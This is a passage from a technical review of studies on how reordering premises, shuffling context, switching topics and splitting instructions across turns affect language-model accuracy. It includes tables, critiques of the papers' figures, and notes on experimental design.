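Random order is not a major obstacle for a strong reasoning model on these puzzles. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 99.9% of the original puzzles, which had up to 1,024 people, compared with 77.1% when it answered without reasoning. The largest losses from reordered premises were in models from 2023 and 2024. Comparing proof order with random order in today's best models would show how much of that weakness remains.

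In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (February 2026), Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues tested four open reasoning models on logical problems with the conditions in either a meaningful or a random order. Each problem is a list of either/or conditions, such as "either Ann is on the blue team or Ben is on the red team", and the model has to decide whether all of them can be true at once. Order had a significant effect on all four types of problem compared, but shuffling raised accuracy on one type, built from groups of linked conditions.

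Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that adjacent linked conditions form misleading local patterns, which shuffling breaks up. They base this explanation on the models' written reasoning, where they also found that the models correctly identified the links when the conditions were in their original order. Moving one connecting condition through the list had no significant effect. They also report that many models restate the problem as an unordered set before solving it.

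Reordering can also prevent errors when the original order suggests a tempting wrong inference. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested models on problems for which a theory of human reasoning predicts a particular wrong conclusion. Reversing the premises significantly reduced these fallacies in most models, as it often does in people.

### Shuffling a finished chain of reasoning

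In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected the completed written reasoning of three models, shuffled its lines, and made each model answer immediately from its own shuffled text.

| Task | Order of lines | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Original | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% |
| | Shuffled | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% |
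| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Original | 58.1% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| | Shuffled | 55.6% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| Competitive programming (CodeElo) | Original | 55.9% | 50.3% | 63.5% |
| | Shuffled | 46.3% | 43.4% | 61.0% |

The paper's summary reports a loss of less than 0.5 points from shuffling lines. That is true for mathematics, but in programming OLMo lost 9.6 points and GPT-OSS lost 6.9. Code usually works only when its lines are in order, so shuffling them does more harm when a model has to copy a drafted program.

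In mathematics, the finished reasoning usually contains the answer, so the model only has to find it. Hiding every occurrence of the answer lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%, and also shuffling the lines lowered it only slightly further, to 71.3%. The text still contained the last calculations, from which the answer often follows in one step.

Shuffling the lines lowered accuracy more when less of the text remained. With the answer and all the letters hidden, GPT-OSS scored 68.1% with the lines in order and 51.8% with them shuffled. The model can apparently use a line such as "so b is 21 or 49" in any position, but relies more on the surrounding lines when only numbers remain. Chen, Liao and colleagues conjecture that models treat finished reasoning as an unordered set of numerical relations. The steps were complete before they were shuffled, so the experiment doesn't show that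 a model could produce the reasoning in any order.

### Chroma's tests of long inputs

Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025) includes a test that reorders only the filler. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Most of its experiments varied the needle-in-a-haystack test, with eight input lengths and 11 needle positions. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, including its own.

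One experiment varied how closely the needle matched the question. The researchers wrote eight needles for each of two questions and measured the match by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the vectors representing the two texts. In short inputs, the better models found even the poorly matched needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for poor matches than for close ones. The needle's position made no notable difference to accuracy, even when it was in the middle of the input.

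Another experiment added distractors. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the answer in the needle was to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's best advice, and another gave the classmate's worst. Unlike the rival codes in some other tests, these sentences leave the question answerable. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effects were larger in longer inputs. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. When uncertain, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often replied that there was no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

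Chroma also tested whether a needle is harder to find when its topic matches the haystack. In a haystack of essays, models found needles about research papers more reliably than needles about writing, but in a haystack of research papers, the needle's topic made almost no difference. Chroma notes that two topics are too few to establish a general rule.

To test the effect of order, the researchers shuffled all the sentences of the haystack. They expected this to make the needle harder to find, since it would no longer interrupt a coherent essay, but all 18 models did better with the shuffled text. Levy and colleagues also found that coherent text was usually more harmful. Their models mostly lost more accuracy when the added text was continuous passages from books than when it was separate paragraphs on similar subjects.

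Dilution by token count can't explain the gain from shuffling, because both versions contain the same sentences. The filler would have to receive less attention when shuffled, or coherent text would have to interfere in some other way. Chroma did not measure attention and does not explain the gain. The study also does not report the size of the average gain, so it supports the claim that shuffling helps but not an estimate of how much.

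A more realistic experiment used 306 questions from LongMemEval, a set of questions about past chats between a user and an assistant, after removing ambiguous ones. The full chat histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and focused versions with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did much better with the focused version. Letting models reason before answering helped with both versions, but they still did worse with the full histories.

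This gap combines several effects, since the focused version removes filler and distractors and also means the model doesn't have to find the relevant text. For the Claude models, much of the gap came from declining to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history lacked the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it contained both. The comparison shows how much selecting the right text can help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

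In a last test, models had to copy texts of 25 to 10,000 words that repeated the same word except for a single different one. Their copies got worse as the texts grew, but the copies also had to be longer, so this loss may come from writing long outputs.

### Order memory in a shuffled novel

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify the order of passages in a long text. They gave two Llama 3.1 models the whole of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 93,000 tokens, followed by two 50-word extracts, and asked which extract came first in the book. They put the same kind of question to 97 people who had recently finished the book.

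When judging the order of two extracts from a novel, people and models did little better than chance if the extracts were close together, and better the further apart they were. Both models reached at least 70% on distant pairs. The researchers then shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, which left each block readable but destroyed the plot. Neither model's accuracy changed significantly, so the models didn't need the plot to judge the order.

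They found a likely mechanism in one attention head in each model. When the model reads an extract again in the question, this head retrieves information about where the extract stood in the long text. The head's output encodes this position along one direction. This signal helps to cause the model's answers, since removing that direction lowered accuracy by 10% to 15%, to near chance, and strengthening it in the smaller model raised accuracy by up to 9%.

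The question was about position in the text, though, not when events happened. If shuffling the novel put the murder after its solution, the correct answer would follow the shuffled order. A model can answer such questions well and still misjudge the sequence of events in a story told out of order.

### How the effect of order depends on the task

Finding a distinct item (the "needle") doesn't require the other sentences to be in any particular order, because their order doesn't change what the needle means. The same is true of reading an answer off finished reasoning. Shuffling can therefore help in both tasks if it makes the surrounding text less distracting. It is still a conjecture that coherent text is more distracting. A test could measure the attention weight on the needle in the coherent and shuffled versions, then change that weight and see whether the accuracy gap closes.

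**Following dependent steps** is more sensitive to order. Suppose the rules are "if A then B" and "if B then C", and A is true. In proof order, a reader can derive B from the first rule and use it in the second. In reverse order, the reader sees "if B then C" before knowing B and has to return to it. Chen, Chi and colleagues suggest that models tend to work from left to right because of either their design or patterns learned from training text, but they tested neither cause.

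Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues tested whether the causal mask, which keeps a model from using later documents when it processes earlier ones, contributes to the order effect. They removed the mask for the input text and trained the eight models on MuSiQue with attention in both directions. The average advantage of forward over backward order shrank from 4.3 points to 1.6, and accuracy in the original order rose in all eight models. The mask therefore contributes to the order effect in this task, but it can't be the only cause, because four of five Flan-T5 models, whose encoders already attend in both directions, still did 3.6 to 4.6 points better with forward order. The researchers attribute this to Flan-T5's training data, which they did not vary.

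A model can reason well while still keeping track of order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with distractors, and asked for G(F(3)). Each problem appeared in 50 orders. The more accurate models represented the different orders more distinctly, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86. After adjustment for model size, the correlation was no longer significant for the three-step problems. Tao did not alter the representations, so it is unknown whether keeping track of order helps a model or only accompanies greater ability.

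The ability to work out when events happened is hardest to test, because the order of sentences is a clue to the order of events. In one R-GSM problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, gets home, spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The fact that he lost 10 bills on the way home appears only after all this. Since he lost them before spending any, he got home with 40 bills and spent 20. That left $400, which he tripled to $1,200 and changed into 240 $5 bills. All four models failed this version. In the wrong answer printed in the paper, the model subtracted the 10 bills at the end and got 290.

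The model's arithmetic was correct, but it followed the order of the sentences instead of the order of events. Some of the R-GSM loss may therefore come from misplacing events in time, and some from having to look back for a needed number. Giving every event an explicit time of day in both the original and reordered versions would help separate these causes. If the accuracy gap between the versions then disappeared, misplaced events would be the more likely cause.

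Written reasoning may help most with this kind of problem. In Chroma's LongMemEval results, models answering without reasoning generally did worst on questions about time, out of three question types. With reasoning, they did better on questions about time than on questions that combine several chat sessions. This compares different sets of questions, so it is weaker evidence than a test that reorders the same events would provide.

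## Reordering and interrupting a conversation

Reordering a conversation's messages can disrupt its discourse flow, and so can a user bringing in another subject. Reordering is harder to test in a conversation than in a list of facts because people revise what they said earlier, so a new order can change the right answer.

### How to scramble the turns

The experimenter starts with a finished conversation that ends in a question with a known answer. They then reorder the earlier messages in blocks of a chosen size, keeping the final question in place.

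| What moves | What stays together | What the shuffle breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | The words of each message | Replies no longer follow the messages they answer |
| Question-answer pairs | Each user message and its reply | References to earlier pairs, such as "and the second one?" |
| Blocks on one subject | All messages about that subject | Links between subjects |

If moving single messages lowers accuracy but moving question-and-reply pairs does not, accuracy probably depends on keeping each reply next to its question rather than on keeping the whole conversation in order.

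Every message keeps its speaker label when the conversation is reordered, because moving "I can't eat nuts" from the user to the assistant would change who said it as well as when. Shuffling individual messages can also put two user messages in a row. Some chat templates reject this and others merge the two, so the experimenter should inspect the token sequence the model receives.

The original and reordered conversations have the same length only if they contain the same assistant replies, which requires a transcript written in advance. If the model writes new replies as the reordered messages arrive, it may ask for clarification or guess, which makes the conversations differ in content and length as well as order. A live test like this is closer to real use, but it measures the effects of all three differences together.

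Shuffling also changes where the evidence appears, and that alone can change accuracy. The experimenter should use several shuffles of each conversation, chosen so that the evidence appears early, in the middle and late equally often in both conditions. The experimenter should also record Kendall's tau for each shuffle.

### When the new order changes the right answer

Suppose a user writes "The budget is 500" and later "Make it 400". The later message sets the budget, so it is 400 in this order and 500 if the messages are swapped. If the experimenter scores both versions against 400, a model that correctly answers 500 to the swapped version loses a point, while a model that ignores the order and always picks 400 gets full marks.

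To catch such cases, someone who hasn't seen the original conversation should answer the question from the scrambled version alone. If their answer differs from the original answer, the scrambled version needs its own answer key. If they can't determine an answer, the experimenter should drop the item.

Timestamps can keep the answer the same when messages are reordered. With "[10:02] The budget is 500", "[10:05] Make it 400" and an instruction that the latest time counts, the budget is 400 in either order. The ordered version needs the timestamps too, so that both have the same length. As with the reordered mathematics problems, comparing results with and without explicit times also helps show whether a model misplaces events in time. If reordering lowers accuracy equally in both cases, the difficulty is more likely something else, such as finding what "it" refers to.

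Another control is a task whose answer doesn't depend on the order of the messages. The bakery problem works if each message makes sense alone, as in "The bakery baked 40 rolls at 6 a.m.", "The bakery sold 28 rolls before noon" and "The bakery baked 10 rolls at 1 p.m." The bakery has 22 rolls at 2 p.m. whatever order the messages come in, so if reordering them lowers a model's score, a change in meaning isn't the cause.

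### Shuffled turns in early dialogue models

Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained small dialogue models on ordinary conversations and shuffled the earlier messages only at test time (*Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*). They measured perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the real next reply. Higher perplexity means a worse prediction. The table shows perplexity before and after shuffling.

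| Conversations | Transformer | Recurrent network with attention |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog (everyday conversations) | 28.73 to 29.55 | 29.65 to 32.19 |
| Persona Chat (small talk) | 40.78 to 42.00 | 42.90 to 49.60 |
| MutualFriends (finding a shared friend) | 10.63 to 11.69 | 10.60 to 11.84 |
| bAbI (scripted restaurant bookings) | 1.07 to 1.45 | 1.06 to 42.27 |

Sankar and colleagues concluded that transformers make little use of the order of messages. The small increase in perplexity on bAbI understates the effect, because it means the average probability of a correct token fell from 93% to 69%. Perplexity is also a weak test on small talk, where a reply such as "How much is it?" can follow many different conversations.

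The transformer had only two layers and hardly used word order either. Shuffling the words inside every message raised its perplexity by at most 0.15. Its insensitivity to turn order is therefore weak evidence about current assistants.

Shuffling hurt performance more in *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding* (2020), where Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues trained a small recurrent classifier to label each message with, for example, its emotion or the user's intent. Shuffling only the test conversations lowered the weighted F1 score by about 4 to 8 points on most tasks. The score fell much more on MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about travel and restaurant bookings.

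| Training conversations | Test conversations | F1 for user intent |
|---|---|---|
| In order | In order | 96.1 |
| In order | Shuffled | 67.9 |
| Shuffled | In order | 91.3 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 90.8 |
| Single messages without context | Single messages without context | 84.3 |

The classifier lost 28 points when only the test conversations were shuffled, but about 5 when the training conversations were shuffled as well. Most of the loss therefore came from the mismatch between training and test, not from information that the shuffle destroyed. In MultiWOZ, a user usually keeps the same intent for several messages, so a classifier trained on ordered conversations can rely on neighbouring messages, which mislead it after a shuffle. On the shuffled test, it did worse than a classifier that saw each message alone.

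In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) trained six dialogue models on ordered conversations and again on shuffled ones, and kept the test input unshuffled. They then trained a simple classifier to perform eight tasks from each model's internal vectors. Average accuracy across the tasks differed by at most 1.8 points between the ordered and shuffled versions. Shuffled training lowered accuracy on sentiment in all six models, by 2.5 to 6.8 points, but never lowered it on naming a conversation's topic, which doesn't depend on the order of turns.

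*Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (Li, Zhang and Ye, 2026) also concerns training data, and presents a method for selecting whole conversations. One step averages the vectors of the user's messages, which gives the same result in any order. Another depends on order, because it favours replies that mention things the user has already raised and add something that earlier replies lacked. On TopDial, one of the paper's conversation tests, Llama-3-8B scored 7.12 out of 10 after training on the selected conversations and 6.58 after training on random ones. It also scored 7.12 without this training, so the selected conversations only avoided the drop caused by random ones. The method also filters out replies in the wrong form, so the result doesn't isolate the value of order.

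None of these experiments scrambles the turns given to a current assistant. The largest models that Saleh and colleagues trained had about 70 million parameters, and the newer experiments on interruptions keep the turns in order.

### Switching tasks in mid-conversation

In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave models six exchanges on one task, all with correct answers, and then a question from another task. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on abstract algebra questions, compared with asking them with no conversation history.

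| Task in the history | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | -10.4% | -7.6% | -19.3% | -22.6% |
| Questions about tweets | -14.1% | -7.6% | -12.3% | -8.5% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | +1.8% | -9.2% | -13.1% | +12.2% |
| Abstract algebra (no switch) | +16.2% | +0.3% | -1.4% | +32.9% |

Most switches lowered accuracy, but some of the changes are very uncertain. The 10.4% drop for GPT-3.5 has a reported spread of ±11.3 points. When the final question was about the sentiment of a film review, switching tasks changed accuracy by between -5.3% and +2.7%. Gupta and colleagues looked for a property of the tasks that would predict the drop in accuracy, but the length of the earlier replies did not predict it, and a ranking of how different the tasks were did so only weakly.

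They also propose a measure that needs no answer key:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(r^* \mid u)}{P(r^* \mid u, h)}\right]$$

This $\tau$ is unrelated to Kendall's tau. Here $u$ is the final question, $h$ is the history, $r^*$ is the reply the model gives without the history, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and histories. A positive value means that the history makes the original reply less likely, not that the new reply is worse. Llama-2-7B had its highest value in these tests, 31.5, when the history was also about abstract algebra, yet its accuracy barely changed. The measure covers the wording of the whole reply, so a history of short answers could raise it just by making the model explain less.

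**A model that loses track of its instructions can seem to reason worse.** In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated exchanges before 198 graduate-level science questions. Some of these exchanges were real chats between people and chatbots. Others were quiz questions on subjects such as law and history, with the task instructions either given only at the start or repeated just before the science question. These are the accuracies when the earlier exchanges totaled 64,000 tokens.

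| Model | No history | Real chats | Quiz, instructions at start | Quiz, instructions repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 48.1% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 45.8% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 42.1% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 38.4% | 19.0% | 36.2% |

Gemini Flash's score fell to 12.8%, the 73% relative drop that the paper highlights. That is about half the score expected from guessing, so a decline in scientific ability can't fully explain it. Hankache and colleagues read the replies and found that many gave answers in a format the scoring program couldn't parse. Repeating the instructions recovered most of the loss.

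The real chats give a better estimate of how much an interruption lowers accuracy, because the instructions were always next to the question. Across all six models, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 6.6 points at 64,000 tokens. GPT-4o had already lost 7.1 points at 4,000 tokens, so the extra length didn't lower its accuracy further. The experiment didn't include a version with the same text in a single message, so it can't separate the effect of the turns from that of the added text.

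### Noticing that the subject has changed

After a user changes the subject, a model should stop using details from the old one. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Continuity* by joining the opening turns of two unrelated conversations. At each user message after the first, the model had to answer, state whether the user had changed the subject, and list the earlier messages relevant to its answer. The first user message of the second conversation is called the pivot, and the model should list no earlier messages there. The over-carry rate is the share of pivots at which it lists any.

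The table shows five of the ten models. F1 measures how well they detected pivots.

| Model | Factual questions: F1 | Over-carry | Personal chat: F1 | Over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.3% | 0.76 | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.6% | 0.70 | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.2% | 0.62 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 44.6% | 0.81 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 88.2% | 0.55 | 94.5% |

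Detecting a pivot and dropping the old subject are separate abilities. In personal chat, GPT-4o mini detected pivots better than o3 but still listed old messages at every pivot. Adding a phrase such as "switching gears" to the pivot raised Llama's F1 in personal chat from 0.55 to 0.77, but its over-carry rate fell only to 92.7%.

Sinha and colleagues did not score the answers. A model may list an old message and still answer correctly, so the over-carry rate doesn't measure how often stale details cause errors. The instructions for personal chat also called for messages with a "consistent persona", which may have encouraged models to list more messages.

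They also moved a single pivot to positions between the 2nd and 20th user turn and found that F1 fell for later pivots in most models. Part of this fall could come from how F1 is calculated. A model that detects 95% of pivots and wrongly reports one at 5% of other turns would have an F1 of 0.88 in a conversation with 4 other turns and 0.64 in one with 20, although it is equally good at every turn. The calculation can't explain the whole fall, because GPT-4o also detected a smaller share of the later pivots.

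### Long sessions with changing aims

*MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) contains sessions averaging 33 turns, built from text commentary on 120 basketball and ice hockey games. The commentary arrives in pieces, and the user repeatedly asks for the score. Depending on the session, the user also asks about earlier events, requests statistics that combine several turns, changes the required format or inserts unrelated mathematics problems. Among 30 model configurations, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 72.4 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 35.8.

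GPT-4o's accuracy at retrieving earlier events fell from 55.1% at 8 turns to 12.8% at 32, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell only from 87.5% to 81.6%. Later questions come after more commentary, so these figures don't separate the effect of more turns from the effect of more text. The sessions with unrelated mathematics problems have no uninterrupted version for comparison, so their scores don't measure how much switching lowers accuracy.

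In a closer comparison, models received the same commentary either in one message or over 20 turns. Most did worse with 20 turns, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well. But when models had to report the score after each piece of commentary, most did better with more turns because each update was smaller. Dividing a text into turns can therefore make scattered events harder to combine, but it can help when each turn produces a useful intermediate result.

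**Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from extra turns to attention sinks.** Each turn adds role markers, which took a notable share of the attention in Qwen2.5-7B. The attention weight on one relevant line of commentary fell from 0.000714 in a single turn to 0.000519 over 10 turns and 0.000274 over 20.

If the line's attention score stayed the same, the tokens added by the 20-turn format would have to receive about 62% of the total attention weight to cause that drop. Strong attention sinks could draw that much, but the line's own score could also have fallen. The evidence comes from attention maps of one small model. Yang and colleagues did not block attention to the markers and check whether accuracy recovered, so the maps don't show that the sinks caused the errors.

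### Requests interrupted by other subjects

*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) uses three tasks to compare direct requests with similar requests inside longer conversations. The first task limited each answer to five sentences and later included a question that invited a long answer. In the second, the model had to choose the right tool for each request, such as a weather service or a calculator. In the third, it had to extract the date, time and number of people for a restaurant booking while the user changed plans or chatted about other things. GPT-5 wrote about 100 dialogues for each condition.

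The table gives accuracy for six of the nine models, first for the direct request and then for the longer conversation.

| Model | Five-sentence limit | Choice of tool | Booking details |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% to 63% | 100% to 99% | 100% to 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% to 24% | 100% to 93% | 96% to 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% to 89% | 100% to 97% | 100% to 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83% to 27% | 100% to 89% | 98% to 88% |
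| Qwen3-32B | 92% to 54% | 100% to 47% | 100% to 89% |
| Ministral-8B | 27% to 11% | 99% to 37% | 100% to 88% |

Compliance with the sentence limit fell the most. The direct version gave the limit in the same message as the question, while the longer version gave it in the first message, several turns earlier. Repeating the limit just before the final question, as Hankache and colleagues did with their instructions, would show how much of the drop comes from this separation.

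Accuracy on this task was 40% at 5 turns, 15% at 8 and 25% at 11, so it didn't fall steadily with the number of turns. Accuracy in choosing a tool depended more clearly on how many tools were relevant in the conversation. It fell from 98% for two tools to 64% for five, though it was 71% for six.

The booking results are less certain. In one example that the paper presents as a model error, the user asks for a table at 7 p.m., mentions that a friend booked for 6 p.m., and then changes the number of people to four. The model answers 7 p.m. for four people, which looks right, but the listed correct answer is 6 p.m. Either the two answers were swapped in print or the answer key is wrong. The key was generated automatically along with the dialogues, and people checked only a sample. The paper is also inconsistent about the average accuracy in the longer conversations. The nine models' scores average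 86%, but the significance test lists 92.4%.

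## Spreading one task over several turns

A model can also lose accuracy when the user explains a single task bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks in a single message and in pieces over several turns. Scores were 39% lower on average when the tasks came in pieces. Five of the six tasks typically fit within 8,000 tokens and the sixth within 20,000, so very long inputs can't explain the loss. According to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026), the paper won a best paper award at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and its test code is public.

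### Cutting an instruction into shards

*Sharding* means splitting one full instruction into pieces, called shards, that the user reveals over several turns. The first version of *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes. The task is to find how long he needs to reach 60. In the sharded version, the first message asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and four more messages mention his sister, his speed, his target and the melting. Since 8 snowballs melt every hour, Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours, but a model that answers before the message about melting would get 3 hours.

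GPT-4o split each instruction into segments and reworded them as chat messages, called shards. Together, the shards had to preserve all the information in the instruction. The first had to state the goal, and the rest had to make sense in any order, which would also make them suitable for tests that shuffle turns. To check the shards, the researchers ran three versions of each instruction ten times each: the original, all the shards in one message, and the same message with the later shards shuffled. They dropped an instruction if either sharded version scored below 80% of the original's score, and reviewed the rest by hand. This left 627 instructions, between 92 and 120 for each task.

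### How the simulated user chooses the next shard

In four of the six tasks, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. Its first message always contains the first shard. After each reply from the tested model, another copy of GPT-4o-mini checks whether the reply contains a full answer, and if so, software scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or no shards remain.

Each conversation receives the score of its best answer. A model given five shards can have up to five attempts, but it has only one when it receives the whole instruction at once. Conversations still score lower than single-turn instructions, even though this rule favours them.

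Published accounts differ on how the shards were ordered. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, write that the original test shuffled them randomly. But Laban and colleagues write that the simulated user picks the shard that best fits the exchange, and the prompt in their appendix confirms this. It instructs GPT-4o-mini to choose the most "basic" and currently most relevant shard, and to reveal at most one per turn. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), who reused the 627 instructions in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, also describe a choice based on the state of the conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues may have confused the order used in the test with the shuffled lists that the researchers used to check the shards.

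The other two tasks, captions and summaries, don't use a language model to simulate the user. For captions, each turn adds a predetermined item, such as the table or the title of the page it came from. For summaries, each turn adds two documents, which the researchers assigned to shards at random.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues put the shards into a logical sequence and reran the four tasks with a simulated user. GPT-4o-mini's average fell from 86.9% with the full instruction to 53.6% in conversation, compared with a fall from 86.8% to 50.4% in the original test. For this model, a better order therefore recovered at most about 3 of the 36 points lost.

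### Five ways to deliver the same information

Laban and colleagues compare five conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | Ability on the task itself |
| Concat | All the shards as a list in one message | Whether the rewording lowers the score |
| Sharded | At most one new shard per turn | The effect of revealing the task gradually |
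| Recap | A Sharded conversation, then a message restating every shard | Whether complete information at the end repairs the damage |
| Snowball | A new shard each turn, plus all the earlier ones again | Whether constant reminders prevent the damage |

The drop in score from Full to Concat comes from the new wording, and the drop from Concat to Sharded comes from revealing the task gradually. Laban and colleagues never told the models that more information would follow. When they added a sentence saying that the user might leave things out and that the model could ask, GPT-4o's average in Sharded conversations rose only from 59.1% to 60.2%.

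In the paper's example conversation, the user asks Llama-3.1-8B for the calories in Andrew's pastries without saying what he baked. The model invents four kinds of pastry and adds up their calories. The user later reveals that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. The model correctly works out 40,000 calories for the rolls and, a turn later, 45,000 for the muffins, but its final answer is 45,000 instead of the total, 85,000.

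### Aptitude and unreliability

In the main experiment, each model attempted each instruction ten times in the Full, Concat and Sharded conditions, for more than 200,000 simulated conversations in total. The temperature was 1, so the ten attempts could differ. Besides the average score, the researchers computed two measures for each instruction:

$$A = P_{90} \qquad U = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

Here $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores. The *aptitude* $A$ measures how well the model does in its best runs, and the *unreliability* $U$ measures the gap between its best and worst runs.

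Suppose ten summaries of the same documents score 20, 20, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90. The average is 63, the aptitude is 90, and the unreliability is 90 − 20 = 70. If four summaries had scored 60 and six had scored 65, the average would still be 63, but the aptitude would be 65 and the unreliability 5.

Averaged over the 15 models, aptitude fell from about 76 in Full to 65 in Sharded, a 15% relative drop (the paper's text also gives 16%). Unreliability rose from about 24 to 50, a 112% increase. The 10th percentile fell from 53 to 15, so the worst runs declined far more than the best ones. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly become less reliable in conversation and lose little of their ability.

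This conclusion depends partly on how the measures treat four of the six tasks, where each answer scores 100 if right and 0 if wrong. If a model solves one of these problems in 8 of 10 runs, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100, the same as if it had solved it in only 2. But falling from 10 correct runs to 8 raises unreliability from 0 to 100. The large increase therefore means that most failures occurred on problems the models could still sometimes solve. It is a poor measure of how often they failed, and the average score is a better one.

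### A loss of 25 points, 27 points or 39%

The table gives the average score on each task over all the models tested, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Task | What the model writes | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Database | A database query | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Actions | Commands for other software | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
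| Math | The answer to a school mathematics problem | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Data-to-Text | A caption for a table | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summary | A summary that cites its sources | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

Answers to the first four tasks are either right or wrong. BLEU scores the captions by how much their wording overlaps with human-written ones, and a language model grades the summaries.

The paper's introduction reports a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a loss of 25 points, or 28% in relative terms. Its abstract gives an average loss of 39%, so the two figures can't describe the same average.

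The published scores support the 39%. For each model and task, Laban and colleagues divided the Sharded score by the Full score, then averaged these ratios over the tasks. The average over the 15 models is 61%, a loss of 39%. Each task's ratio has equal weight, so the 8 points lost on summaries, where scores were low to begin with, lower the average more than the 21 points lost on code.

The fall from 90 to 65 doesn't match the scores. Averaged over every combination of model and task, the scores drop from 66.7 to 39.9, or about 27 points. On the right-or-wrong tasks alone, they drop from 84.2 to 49.4, or about 35 points. The 25-point fall is close to the overall drop, but the starting score of 90 is too high for an average over all models and tasks.

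Concat scores averaged 95.1% of Full scores, so rewording explains little of the overall loss. The average is this high partly because the researchers had already removed instructions that scored much worse in their sharded wording. The effect of rewording also varied by task, accounting for 6.5 of the 21 points lost on Code and about 1 of the 27 lost on Math.

**Stronger models lost nearly as much as weaker ones.** Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 36% on average and Llama-3.1-8B lost 38%. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%, so reasoning before each reply did not prevent the loss.

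### Reminders, larger pieces and lower temperature

Laban and colleagues tested Recap and Snowball on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

Recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, and Snowball recovered less than a fifth. For GPT-4o mini, Recap recovered 44% and Snowball recovered 31%, which is above the 15% to 20% that the paper reports for Snowball. Recap's final message tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong and gives it another attempt, with only the best answer counted. A real user could not easily provide either advantage.

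Even so, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in Recap than in Concat. Both conditions put every shard in the last message, so missing information can't explain the gap. The main difference is that Recap's input also includes the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies.

Revealing the information in larger pieces didn't remove the loss. The researchers took 31 instructions with eight shards each and merged the shards to make versions with one to seven shards. With one, two and eight shards, GPT-4o's unreliability was 19, 49 and 71, and its aptitude was 100, 87 and 90. They conclude that splitting a task into two shards is enough to cause the problem and that finer splits matter little. But GPT-4o's unreliability kept rising with more shards, while GPT-4o mini's levelled off after three.

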